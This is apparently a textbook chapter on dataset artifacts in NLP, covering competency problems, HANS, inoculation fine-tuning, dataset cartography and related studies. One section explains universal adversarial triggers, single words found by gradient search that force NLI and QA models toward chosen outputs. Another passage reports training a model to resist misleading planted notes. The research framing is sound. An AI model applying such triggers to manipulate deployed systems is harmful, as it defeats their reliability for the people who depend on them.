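Ranking words by PMI favors those that nearly always occur with one label and can miss a common word that occurs only slightly more often with one label than with the others. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for a stricter standard, that no single word should be informative about the label in a task that requires understanding language. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, since the reviewer may negate it or be sarcastic. They call a task that meets this standard a competency problem.

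They also explain how real datasets come to depart from it. Imagine a task with two labels and a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever an example combines a certain word with label 0, the writer throws it back with probability r and draws again. All the examples that combine the word with label 1 survive, but only a share 1 − r of those with label 0 do:

p(label 1 | word) = ½ ÷ (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

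If r is 0.2, 55.6% of the examples containing the word have label 1, instead of 50%. Collecting more examples from the same writers makes this bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result resembles the biases in existing datasets, not that people write examples this way.

To detect such biases they calculate a z-statistic for each word:

z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n)

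Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third for SNLI. They used a 1% significance level and corrected for testing 28,000 words, so z has to be about 5 before a word counts as biased. The table applies both measures to three invented words. The first two are from the PMI example.

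| Word | Appearances | Share with one label | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.84 | 38.0 |
| B | 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| C | 40,000 | 40% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 28.3 |

Word C has a PMI near zero but a very large z, because a deviation of seven points over 40,000 appearances is almost certainly not due to chance. SNLI contains many words like this. The words "for" and "to" had the highest z for "neutral", and "there" had the highest for "entailment".

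Gardner and colleagues then checked whether such words influence a model. They used a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, already fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they gave it the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, one at a time with no other text. The average probability it assigned to the label was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They acknowledge that a single word is a very unnatural input and that the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

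The same test may explain one of the failures on contrast sets. The parser that had to attach "with forks" or "with meatballs" mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a sentence. Gardner and colleagues tested verb-preposition pairs in a standard collection of parsed English and found that many of the pairs in the contrast set were correlated, or nearly so, with one of the two answers. A parser that had learned these correlations would keep its answer when the rest of the phrase changed. Gardner and colleagues also found correlations that are facts of grammar, which a parser should learn. For instance, "of" hardly ever attaches to "have".

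### Correlations that do no harm

A large z means that a correlation is probably real, but it may still be harmless. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with restaurant reviews such as "The pizza was delicious." Suppose that 90% of reviews mentioning pizza are positive because these reviewers like pizza, and that 90% of reviews containing "delicious" are positive, while the other 10% say the food was not delicious. If both words are equally common, they have the same PMI and z.

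Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change whether a review is positive, whereas replacing "delicious" with "greasy" does. A model that relies on "pizza" will therefore make errors when reviewers prefer sushi, while one that relies on "delicious" will make errors only where negation is more common or the word has changed its meaning. Eisenstein concludes that a word must correlate with the label to be a misleading cue in the causal sense, but that correlation isn't sufficient, and that distinguishing misleading cues from legitimate ones takes knowledge of the task. He also shows that, in his example, all words would be uninformative about the label only if reviewers used negation exactly half the time for both positive and negative opinions, a condition that real text will almost never meet.

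*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the correct label often depends on the feature that misleads the model. In NLI, for example, adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis usually makes it false, so a model that ignored "not" would also make mistakes. The error is to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction regardless of the premise.

Even a dataset that passes the single-word test can reward a shortcut. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut,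 but Schwartz and Stanovsky show that balancing ever longer combinations eventually leaves nothing in the data for a model to learn.

A list of correlated words is therefore best treated as a list of candidates. Someone who knows the task still has to judge which of them could mislead a model, and some cues won't be on the list.

### Trigger words that match the cues

Researchers can also start with the model, find out which words control its output, and then look for those words in the data. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a single word that would push a model toward a chosen label when placed in front of any hypothesis. Formally, they looked for the trigger t that minimizes the average loss for the target label ỹ over all inputs x:

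minimize over t: average of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

They started with the word "the". At each step they used the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would alter the loss, to pick promising replacements. They then tried these on a batch of examples and kept the best one.

The trigger "Nobody" reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailed SNLI pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%, and it made Decomposable Attention predict "contradiction" for 99.4% of them. A third model, which was not used to find the triggers, lost as much accuracy on these pairs as the two that were.

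Wallace and colleagues then ranked all the words in SNLI by PMI and checked where the triggers fell. "Nobody" had the highest PMI for contradiction, and "sleeping" and "cats" were in the top 0.01%. Words chosen only for their high PMI, without any search, also worked as triggers. "Tv" reduced Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailed pairs to 1.45%, and "no" reduced it to 2.26%. *MINIMAL* (2021) likewise found that the words most informative about the label can act as triggers.

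No trigger did much to turn contradictions into entailments, and the models' accuracy on contradictions fell by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment mainly when the two sentences share many words, as results on HANS suggest, and no single word can increase the overlap with every premise.

This evidence has limits. Putting "nobody" in front of a sentence may change its meaning, so some of the model's new answers may be correct, though this is harder to argue for "tv". Some triggers also don't match a cue. For example, "conspicuous", a trigger for entailment, was only in the 22nd percentile for PMI. The biggest problem is that random words can reduce accuracy nearly as much. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later paper on the same technique, compares triggers found by gradient search with a baseline of random words. On one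 group of SNLI examples, the random word "sisters" reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 0.6%, while the search found "mars", which reduced it to 0.1%. If many ordinary words can cause such failures, finding that one of them is also a cue in the data is weaker evidence that the cue is responsible.

The explanation also works less well for question answering. On SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues looked for short strings that would make BiDAF give a fixed answer to every question of a certain type, such as "new york" for every "where" question. One string succeeded 42.9% of the time. When they surrounded "new york" with words that often occur near the answers to "where" questions, the best result was 19.9%, hardly better than the 16.9% for "new york" alone. Simple word associations in SQuAD therefore can't fully explain the triggers. BiDAF seemed to match the type of answer to the type of question, since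 the trigger worked every time when the question contained only the word "where".

### Changing the data and training again

When a failure matches a cue, the researcher knows that the training data rewarded a shortcut and that the model behaves as if it had learned that shortcut. The model might still have failed without the cue, as Decomposable Attention would on any pair that depends on word order. To find out, the researcher has to change the data and retrain a model of the same design.

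McCoy and colleagues did this by generating 30,000 new pairs from the 30 HANS templates, none of them identical to a HANS test pair, and adding them to MultiNLI. This made the training set about 8% larger. On the pairs where the shortcuts fail, ESIM and BERT then scored 100% and SPINN scored between 90% and 100%. BERT's score on MultiNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The three models' designs had therefore not prevented them from getting such pairs right.

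Decomposable Attention also improved, but not on every type of example. It scored 100% where the constituent shortcut fails, 74% where the subsequence shortcut fails and only 26% where lexical overlap fails. The constituent pairs depend on particular words such as "unless" or "probably", which a model can recognize without knowing their position. Many of the overlap pairs depend on word order alone, which Decomposable Attention ignores. The new data also lowered this model's accuracy on MultiNLI by 6.4 points. Its original failure on HANS thus came from both the training data and the model's inability to use word order.

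The experiment shows that better data was enough to fix the other three models on these templates, but not that MultiNLI was inadequate for every model. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, trained two sizes of BERT on the same data. The smaller one scored 55% and the larger one 83% where the lexical overlap shortcut fails, and 9% and 31% where the subsequence shortcut fails. The larger model apparently learned more from the same few counterexamples, so whether a dataset is too weak depends partly on the model trained on it. Some of the difference may be luck, because HANS scores vary a lot with the random seed used in training. McCoy and colleagues' BERT, the same version as the smaller one here, scored 16% on the overlap pairs.

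The models could also have done well on HANS by memorizing its templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues retrained them five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those six. The results for BERT were mixed:

| Template left out of training | Correct label | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | not entailed | 0% | 100% |
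| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | not entailed | 25% | 97% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | entailed | 100% | 0% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran" | entailed | 100% | 3% |

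The first two rows suggest that BERT learned something more general than the templates it saw. The two passive templates suggest the opposite. When the added data contained only entailed passives, BERT continued to call every passive pair entailed. When it contained only non-entailed ones, BERT called them all non-entailed, including those it had previously got right. It had probably learned to associate passive premises with a single label, which is a new shortcut that the added data had created. (Min and colleagues later tried an addition that relied less on templates, by rearranging the grammar of MultiNLI's own sentences.)

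McCoy and colleagues also tried BERT on another group's test, which uses comparisons such as one animal being "not more nasty than" another. The HANS templates contain no comparisons. On pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, the added data raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suggest that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

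Adding 30,000 examples at once can't show how many of them were necessary. MultiNLI already had 261 counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, but these were too few to keep BERT from relying on it. McCoy and colleagues did not determine how many more it would have needed.

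## Fine-tuning on a small sample of the challenge set

Liu and colleagues used far fewer challenge examples than McCoy and colleagues, from a handful to 1,000, and they tracked two scores. The challenge score should rise if the model can learn what it lacks from examples, and the original score should stay where it was. They call the method inoculation because it exposes a model, the patient, to a little of what makes it fail. (Inoculation prompting, which *Objective Matters* (2026) describes as training on examples that openly request bad behavior, is a different method.)

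### The procedure

The experiment needs an original dataset with training, development and test portions, and a challenge set with a training portion and a test portion.

1. Train the model on the original training data and record its score on both test sets.
2. Draw 1,000 random examples from the challenge training portion. Take the smaller samples from within the larger ones, so that a sample of 100 contains every example in the sample of 5.
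3. For each sample size, take the model from step 1 and continue training it on the sample alone.
4. After each epoch, which is one pass through the sample, check the score on the original development set. If it has not improved, halve the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters. Stop after five epochs without improvement.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with several starting learning rates and keep the run with the best challenge score.
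6. Record that run's score on both test sets.

The samples are nested, so a larger sample differs from a smaller one only by its extra examples. Liu and colleagues use the original development set in step 4 to avoid using any more challenge data and to check that the model has not completely forgotten the original task.

Gap closure measures how much of the original performance gap the fine-tuning removed:

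gap closure = (challenge score after − challenge score before) ÷ (original score before − challenge score before)

Here are three invented models that all start with a gap of 30 points:

| Model | Original score, before → after | Challenge score, before → after | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 → 79 | 50 → 77 | 27 ÷ 30 = 90% |
| B | 80 → 80 | 50 → 52 | 2 ÷ 30 = 7% |
| C | 80 → 65 | 50 → 77 | 27 ÷ 30 = 90% |

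Models A and C have the same gap closure, but C has lost 15 points on the original test, so gap closure means little without the change in the original score. The formula divides by the gap before fine-tuning so that a drop in the original score doesn't increase gap closure. If a model's original score fell from 80 to 60 while its challenge score rose from 50 to 55, the two scores would end up only 5 points apart, which might look like a repair, but its gap closure would be 17%.

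Model A learned the challenge examples quickly and kept its earlier ability, so its design could handle both and its original training data probably lacked suitable examples. Liu and colleagues call this Outcome 1, which points to a dataset weakness. Model B was given suitable examples but did not improve, which they take as a sign of a model weakness (Outcome 2).

Model C's pattern, Outcome 3, is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that the challenge data contradicts the original data, perhaps because its labels occur in different proportions or because one dataset has an annotation artifact that the other lacks. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) instead treats this outcome as possible overfitting, where the model adapts too closely to the fine-tuning examples.

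Results can also fall between the patterns, as when a model closes half the gap but loses three points on the original test. Liu and colleagues set no cutoffs and say only that such cases need deeper analysis.

### Six challenge sets

Liu and colleagues tried the method on five of the stress tests that Naik and colleagues built, using ESIM and Decomposable Attention models trained on MultiNLI. They also tried it on Adversarial SQuAD, Jia and Liang's set of passages with distracting sentences, using the question-answering networks BiDAF and QANet.

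| Challenge set | Effect on the challenge score | Effect on the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | Stays high |
| Negation | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | Little change | Little change |
| Length mismatch | Little change | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | ESIM closes the whole gap with 100 examples, Decomposable Attention with 750 | Falls substantially |
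| Adversarial SQuAD | BiDAF closes over 60% of the gap with 400 examples | Falls by about 7% |

A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training data. Since so few were enough on the word-overlap and negation tests, Liu and colleagues concluded that these tests exploit gaps in MultiNLI that are easy to fill. The result doesn't show that ESIM understands negation. Every hypothesis in the negation test ends in "and false is not true", so a model can recover by learning to ignore those five words. (Rozen and colleagues later studied more systematically whether such gains carry over to new kinds of example.)

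On the spelling test, by contrast, the standard ESIM didn't adapt. It looks up each word as a unit, so a misspelling can turn a familiar word into an unknown one. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also reads the letters of each word. This version didn't adapt either, and they concluded that ESIM's weakness goes beyond how it represents words.

The length test is less informative, at least for ESIM, which scored only 2.5 points lower on it than on the original test. With a gap this small, narrowing it by one point closes 40% of it, so the percentage closed is unreliable. The gap stayed the same after fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence of a fundamental flaw.

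On Adversarial SQuAD, the distracting sentence always comes at the end of the passage. Liu and colleagues think BiDAF probably learned to ignore the last sentence, since Jia and Liang had already found that models trained on such passages can do so. This would also explain some of the drop in performance on ordinary SQuAD passages, where the last sentence sometimes contains the answer.

Current language models can learn how a test is constructed in the same way. *Zuse* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to resist misleading notes planted in multiple-choice questions. After training, the model followed the notes in 0.2% of cases, down from 37.6%, but its accuracy was higher with the notes (81.7%) than without them (75.6%). Every note had named a wrong option, so the model could use the notes to rule options out. In a later run, some of the notes named the correct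 option, and accuracy was 71.9% with the notes and 75.5% without them. That run also left out some other training examples, so the two runs aren't perfectly comparable. Still, a model that scores higher with an attack than without it has probably learned something about how the attack works.

### Three rules for the numerical test

The result on numerical reasoning looks odd beside the finding of Naik and colleagues that models do no quantitative reasoning. ESIM could hardly have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues explain the result with three rules that need no arithmetic, only a check for the phrases "more than" and "less than". The test has 7,596 pairs, 2,532 with each label, and the rules apply in this order:

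| Rule | Pairs covered | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence contains either phrase | 1,235 | contradiction | 1,235 |
| The premise contains one of them | 2,664 | neutral | 2,532 |
| Only the hypothesis contains one of them | 3,697 | entailment | 2,466 |
| All three rules | 7,596 | | 6,233 (82%) |

Liu and colleagues' appendix has "premise" and "hypothesis" the other way around in the last two rules, but this looks like a slip, because it conflicts with how Naik and colleagues built the test. To write an entailed hypothesis, their program changed a number in the premise and put one of the phrases in front of it, as in the claim that Tim has "less than 750 pounds" of cement. To make a neutral pair, it swapped the two sentences of an entailed pair, which moved the phrase into the premise. (The appendix also gives the last count once as 2,446, but only 2,466 produces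 the stated total.)

Liu and colleagues did not show that ESIM learned these particular rules. If it did, the rules would explain why its MultiNLI score fell. Most MultiNLI pairs probably contain neither phrase, and a model that applied the first rule would label them all contradictions. The third rule also conflicts with MultiNLI, where these phrases often occur with the contradiction label.

Liu and colleagues conclude that when a model quickly masters a challenge set but gets worse at the original task, the challenge set probably covers only a narrow part of the skill it is named after. For numerical reasoning, the main finding is therefore a flaw in the challenge set. It is still unclear whether ESIM could learn to compare quantities from better examples.

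### Learning rate and forgetting

Step 5 keeps the run with the best challenge score, regardless of its score on the original test. Suppose one learning rate gives 78 on the challenge set and 62 on the original test, and another gives 76 and 79. The procedure would keep the first run and report damage to the original task, although the second run shows that the model can do well on both. Choosing runs this way also slightly inflates the challenge score, because the procedure has no separate challenge data for making the choice.

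Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, changed this step. For each sample size they trained several versions of the model with different settings and kept the one with the highest average:

selection score = (challenge score + original score) ÷ 2

In the invented example, the first run scores 70 and the second 77.5, so the averaging rule selects the second. Richardson and colleagues call the method lossless inoculation, but the original score can still fall. For example, the average still rises when a run gains 12 points on the challenge set and loses 10 on the original test. They also mention maximizing the challenge score while limiting how far the original score may fall. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) later used the averaging rule for a test of negation.

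Richardson and colleagues applied this method to eight sets of generated examples, fine-tuning on 50 to 3,000 examples. Six sets test basic logic. In one example, John is taller than Gordon and Erik, and Mitchell is as tall as John, which doesn't settle whether Erik is taller than Gordon. The other two sets test monotonicity, meaning what follows when a more general or more specific word replaces another. "All dogs danced" entails "all poodles danced" but not "all mammals danced".

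| Model after fine-tuning | Logic | Monotonicity | Average change on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 97.8% | −1.3 points |
| ESIM | 86.4% | 96.5% | −5.9 points |
| Decomposable Attention | 71.7% | 93.5% | −6.7 points |

Outcome 3 depends on the model as well as the data. ESIM and Decomposable Attention lost accuracy on MultiNLI even though the selection rule penalized such losses, so a poor choice of learning rate doesn't fully explain the outcome. Neither does a conflict between the two datasets, because BERT learned the same challenge data with little loss of accuracy on MultiNLI. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019) found a similar difference when it taught question-answering models about synonyms. ESIM lost 7% on its original task, while BERT and RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, lost about 1%. Decomposable Attention had particular trouble with comparisons such as the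 one about John and Erik, which Richardson and colleagues attribute to its insensitivity to word order.

The original score can also fall because the model forgets. Step 3 trains it only on challenge examples, which don't exercise all of the original skill, so the model may lose some of that skill even if the two tasks are compatible. Richardson and colleagues note that versions with a poor average score were often prone to forgetting.

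Researchers can check for forgetting by mixing the challenge examples with the original training data, as McCoy and colleagues did with their HANS-like pairs. In their experiment, Decomposable Attention still lost accuracy on MultiNLI, which ordinary forgetting can't explain because the original examples were present throughout training. The model probably couldn't fit both kinds of data, which would make this a model weakness even though the original score fell. Mixing takes more compute, however, because the researcher has to train on the whole original dataset each time.

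### Skewed labels

The method assumes that the labels in the challenge sample are roughly balanced. In the antonym test, every label is "contradiction", so a model fine-tuned on it may learn to give that answer every time. It would then get only about a third of a balanced three-label test right. This result would look like Outcome 3 but wouldn't show whether the model understands opposites. Liu and colleagues left the antonym test out of their main experiments.

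A milder version of this problem may affect *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021), a later study of inference from tables. Its premises come from the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages. One table lists the album *Breakfast in America* as released on 29 March 1979, which contradicts the hypothesis that it came out at the end of 1979. Changing "March" to "December" makes the table entail the hypothesis. A model that relies on what it learned about the album in pretraining, or on a cue in the hypothesis, will miss the change.

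Annotators made 942 such edits to examples from the ordinary test set and 885 to training examples. When they checked each other's work on the test edits, they confirmed 87% of the labels. RoBERTa scored 72.0% on the unedited versions and 44.0% on the edited ones. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned it on up to 300 examples with altered facts:

| Test | Before | After 300 examples |
|---|---|---|
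| Altered tables, label changes | 44.0% | 52.1% |
| Altered tables, label stays the same | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| Unedited versions of altered examples | 72.0% | 65.6% |
| Ordinary test set | 74.9% | 67.3% |
| Test set with reworded, misleading hypotheses | 65.6% | 62.2% |
| Test set on new topics | 64.9% | 57.6% |

Fine-tuning closed about 29% of the gap on the edits that change the label, but it reduced accuracy on all three original test sets. Gupta and colleagues classify this as Outcome 3. They suspect that the model uses artifacts in the original data that no longer work in the altered data, and vice versa. They think a good model should handle both kinds of data after fine-tuning, so they call for better models or training methods.

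Part of the loss may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned to avoid the neutral label. The edits involved only entailments and contradictions, so the fine-tuning examples apparently included no neutral ones. A second experiment, in which Gupta and colleagues edited the hypotheses instead of the tables, supports this explanation. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.4% on the original entailments and contradictions that had edited versions, but from 74.9% to 67.2% on the full ordinary test set, which includes neutral examples. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from neutral examples. In the altered-table experiment, however, the model also lost 6.4 points on the other two labels, so missing neutral examples can't explain the whole loss there.

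### When a model does not adapt

Liu and colleagues interpret Outcome 2 as a fundamental weakness of the model, but a model that fails to learn from 1,000 examples may still learn from 100,000. The spelling test changes a random word in a random way, so 1,000 examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible misspellings, whereas every example in the negation test contains the same phrase.

Fine-tuning can also stop too early, because it ends when the score on the original development set stops improving, and that score has usually leveled off before fine-tuning begins. Training may end after little more than five epochs, even if the challenge score is still rising. With 100 examples in batches of 32, five epochs are only 20 updates. A poorly chosen learning rate can also hide an ability. Gupta and colleagues tried three learning rates, and with two of them the model did not converge to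 a good solution.

A model's failure to learn from added examples is stronger evidence of a weakness in the model when another model learns from the same examples. Naik and colleagues added a copy of every MultiNLI training pair with "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis, and retrained two of their models on the doubled dataset. The simple baseline rose from 51.4% to 68.9% on the negation test and kept its score of 70.2% on MultiNLI. The model that had been best on MultiNLI rose only from 39.5% to 49.3% on the negation test, and its MultiNLI score fell from 74.2% to 66.6%. A shortage of examples can't explain that failure, because there were hundreds of thousands of them and a simpler network learned from them. The fault could still lie in the training settings rather than the network's design, and neither this experiment nor Liu and colleagues' can separate the two.

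A conclusion about one model doesn't necessarily apply to others. On the spelling test, ESIM's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 51.1%, while the accuracy of a model that builds its word representations partly from letters fell only from 73.7% to 68.3%. So even if ESIM can't learn to handle typing errors, some neural networks already handle them fairly well.

### Choosing which examples to use

A random sample may contain many examples that teach the model little. Chen and Tanrikulu (*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, 2024) found that only 728 of the 1,787 examples in their version of Adversarial SQuAD contained a distracting sentence. They proposed selecting the fine-tuning examples by dataset cartography, a method for mapping training data developed by Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (*Dataset Cartography*, 2020).

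Dataset cartography records the probability p that a model gives to an example's correct label after each of E training epochs. It then calculates two numbers for every example, the average of these probabilities and their standard deviation:

confidence: μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) ÷ E

variability: σ = √( [(p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] ÷ E )

These invented examples show the three regions of the map:

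| Probability of the correct label over four epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Easy to learn |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Hard to learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Ambiguous |

"Ambiguous" here means that the model's predictions fluctuate, though people may also find some of these examples unclear. These labels depend on the model used to make the map, so the same example may fall in a different region with another model.

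Hard examples often have wrong labels. In one item from WinoGrande, a dataset that tests which of two names fits a blank, Amy's handwriting was meticulous and Cynthia's was sloppy because one of them was careless, and the answer is wrongly given as Amy. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to flag likely labeling errors from a model's low confidence in the given label, then relabeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples each from WinoGrande and SNLI. Of the flagged examples, 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI were mislabeled or unclear, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged ones. Fine-tuning on the hardest challenge examples could therefore teach a model the challenge set's labeling errors.

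Ambiguous examples were more useful. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on QNLI, a dataset derived from SQuAD, and tested it on Adversarial SQuAD. The model scored 81.7% when trained on all the data, 78.3% when trained on a random third, and 83.9% when trained on the most ambiguous third. Its score on ordinary QNLI data was about the same with the ambiguous third (93.8%) as with the full set (93.7%).

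But a model can't always learn from ambiguous examples alone. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa did no better than chance when trained on the most ambiguous 17% of the data or less, although it could learn from random samples as small as about 5%. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones was enough to fix this. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022) also reports that models trained on small ambiguous datasets performed worse. This may matter less for inoculation, where the model has already learned the original task.

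Chen and Tanrikulu adapted the method to question answering by replacing the probability with the F1 score of the model's answer. They trained ELECTRA, a small model, on Adversarial SQuAD for five epochs and picked the examples whose F1 varied most. Then they fine-tuned the original SQuAD model on those examples for one epoch. They tested it on four datasets, including TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, and a version of Adversarial SQuAD with the sentences shuffled so that the distracting sentence wasn't always last.

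| Fine-tuning examples | SQuAD F1 | Adversarial SQuAD F1 | Shuffled version F1 | TriviaQA F1 | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 | |
| 700 random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 | 67% |
| 700 with distracting sentences | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 73% |
| 500 ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 | 81% |

The ambiguous examples closed more of the gap than the larger random sample did, and the gain on the shuffled version suggests that the model learned more than to skip the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu also claim that their method lowers scores on other datasets less, but their own figures don't support this. The model lost more with ambiguous examples than with random ones on both SQuAD (2.7 points against 2.1) and TriviaQA (2.9 against 1.8). After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the scores on SQuAD and Adversarial SQuAD were only 0.2 points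 apart, partly because the SQuAD score had fallen.

They also report better results on every type of question, and suggest that the model may have become better at understanding complex ones. Accuracy on "why" questions rose from 32.4% to 41.2%, but there were only 34 of them, so the model answered only three more correctly.

A bigger problem is that Chen and Tanrikulu describe no separate test portion of the challenge set. If they tested on all 1,787 examples, the model had already trained on 500 of them, or 28%. Its answers on those 500 had varied a lot, so memorizing them could help more than memorizing random ones. The shuffled version wouldn't reveal any memorization, because it contains the same questions and answers.

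The selection also required training on the whole challenge set first, so the method used far more challenge data than the 500 examples. That may be acceptable for someone who only wants a better model. For diagnosis, a random sample is easier to interpret because it shows how the model responds to typical challenge examples rather than to those expected to help most.

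## Testing whether the repair extends beyond the challenge set

A model that recovers after fine-tuning on challenge examples may have learned the missing skill, or it may have learned how those examples are built. The training and test portions of a challenge set usually come from the same templates or rules, so a high score on the test portion fits both explanations. If the model learned only the format, the recovery doesn't show that a lack of examples caused the original failure. To find out which it learned, testers can change the test examples in a way that should not affect a model that has the skill.

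### Two skills, tested on unfamiliar examples

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, raised this objection to inoculation and tested it on two skills. One is recognizing dative alternation, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", which mean the same thing. The other is comparing numbers, as when "There are 3 apples on the table" entails that there are more than 2.

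They generated examples in four steps:

1. Find a suitable premise in MultiNLI, such as "Even our noble Saudi allies aren't willing to lend us their air bases."
2. Replace at least four stretches of the sentence with slots, but keep the words that the skill depends on, in this case "lend".
3. Have crowdworkers write six fillers for each slot, and combine them into hundreds of new premises. One says that the allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land.
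4. Generate hypotheses by rule. That the allies will lend some of their land to Italy is an entailment. That they will lend Italy counts as a contradiction, although "neutral" would be defensible too.

For numbers, the rules change the number and the phrase before it. A premise with "more than 4" entails "more than 3", contradicts "3", and neither entails nor contradicts "more than 5".

BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84.7% on ordinary MultiNLI data, 50.8% on the dative examples and 39.8% on the numerical ones. It classified nearly all the dative entailments correctly but only 2% of the dative contradictions, as a model that relies on overlapping words would.

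Rozen and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT in the usual way, on a mixture of all the data, and tested it on templates it had not seen. With 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on the contradictions rose to about 90%. The model needed more numerical examples, but seemed to have learned the skill after 10,000. Liu and colleagues' method would diagnose a dataset weakness in both cases.

The researchers then made the training and test examples differ in one respect at a time:

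| Skill | Difference between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datives | Simple or complex sentences | Training on simple sentences works less well for complex ones |
| Datives | A new main verb | Little difference |
| Numbers | Simple or complex sentences | A gap of at most 3.2% after 3,000 examples |
| Numbers | A new range of numbers | Below 70% even after 20,000 examples |

For datives, the first diagnosis mostly holds. BERT applied the pattern to verbs that were missing from the fine-tuning data, but it needed complex sentences in training to do well on complex sentences. (A simple sentence has fewer than 16 words and a complex one more than 25, with the verb buried deeper in the grammar.)

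For numbers, Rozen and colleagues conclude instead that the model has an inherent weakness. After training on numbers from 30 to 49, it did well on new examples in that range, but not on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. They suspect that it mostly memorized pairs of numbers, which is plausible because the training range allows only 3,600 combinations. Twenty numbers make 400 ordered pairs, and each number in a pair can stand alone or follow "more than" or "less than". A sample of 20,000 examples could include each combination five times.

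But this doesn't prove that BERT can't learn to compare numbers. In the first experiment the numbers ran from 2 to 999, which allows almost a million ordered pairs, and the model became nearly perfect after 100,000 examples. If the numbers were spread evenly over the range, the model can't have seen most of the pairs it was tested on. So BERT may learn a fairly general rule from a wide range of numbers but fail to extend a rule learned from a narrow range. Whether to call that a model weakness depends on how much a learner should infer about 60 and 70 from examples that stop at 49.

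### A missed connection or missing knowledge

McCoy and colleagues repaired most of BERT's failure on HANS with 30,000 HANS-like examples, but the repair did not extend to some of the templates they withheld from training. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) set out two explanations for the original failure and worked out what each predicted.

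The missed connection hypothesis, which McCoy and colleagues had suggested, is that BERT represents the relevant grammatical information but did not learn to apply it from MultiNLI. If so, a few examples of one grammatical construction should be enough to improve its performance, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that BERT lacks some of the grammatical information. It would then have to learn each construction from scratch, so it would need many more examples, and learning one construction would do little for the others. The two hypotheses can be true of different constructions.

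To test this, Min and colleagues took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped the subject and the object. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise, and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" became a hypothesis labeled as not entailed. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MultiNLI and trained BERT 15 times for each size. Some of the labels were wrong. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too.

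On HANS pairs where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy rose from 28% to 46% with the small set, 71% with the medium set and 73% with the large set. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. The medium set, about 0.1% of the size of MultiNLI, produced nearly all of the gain.

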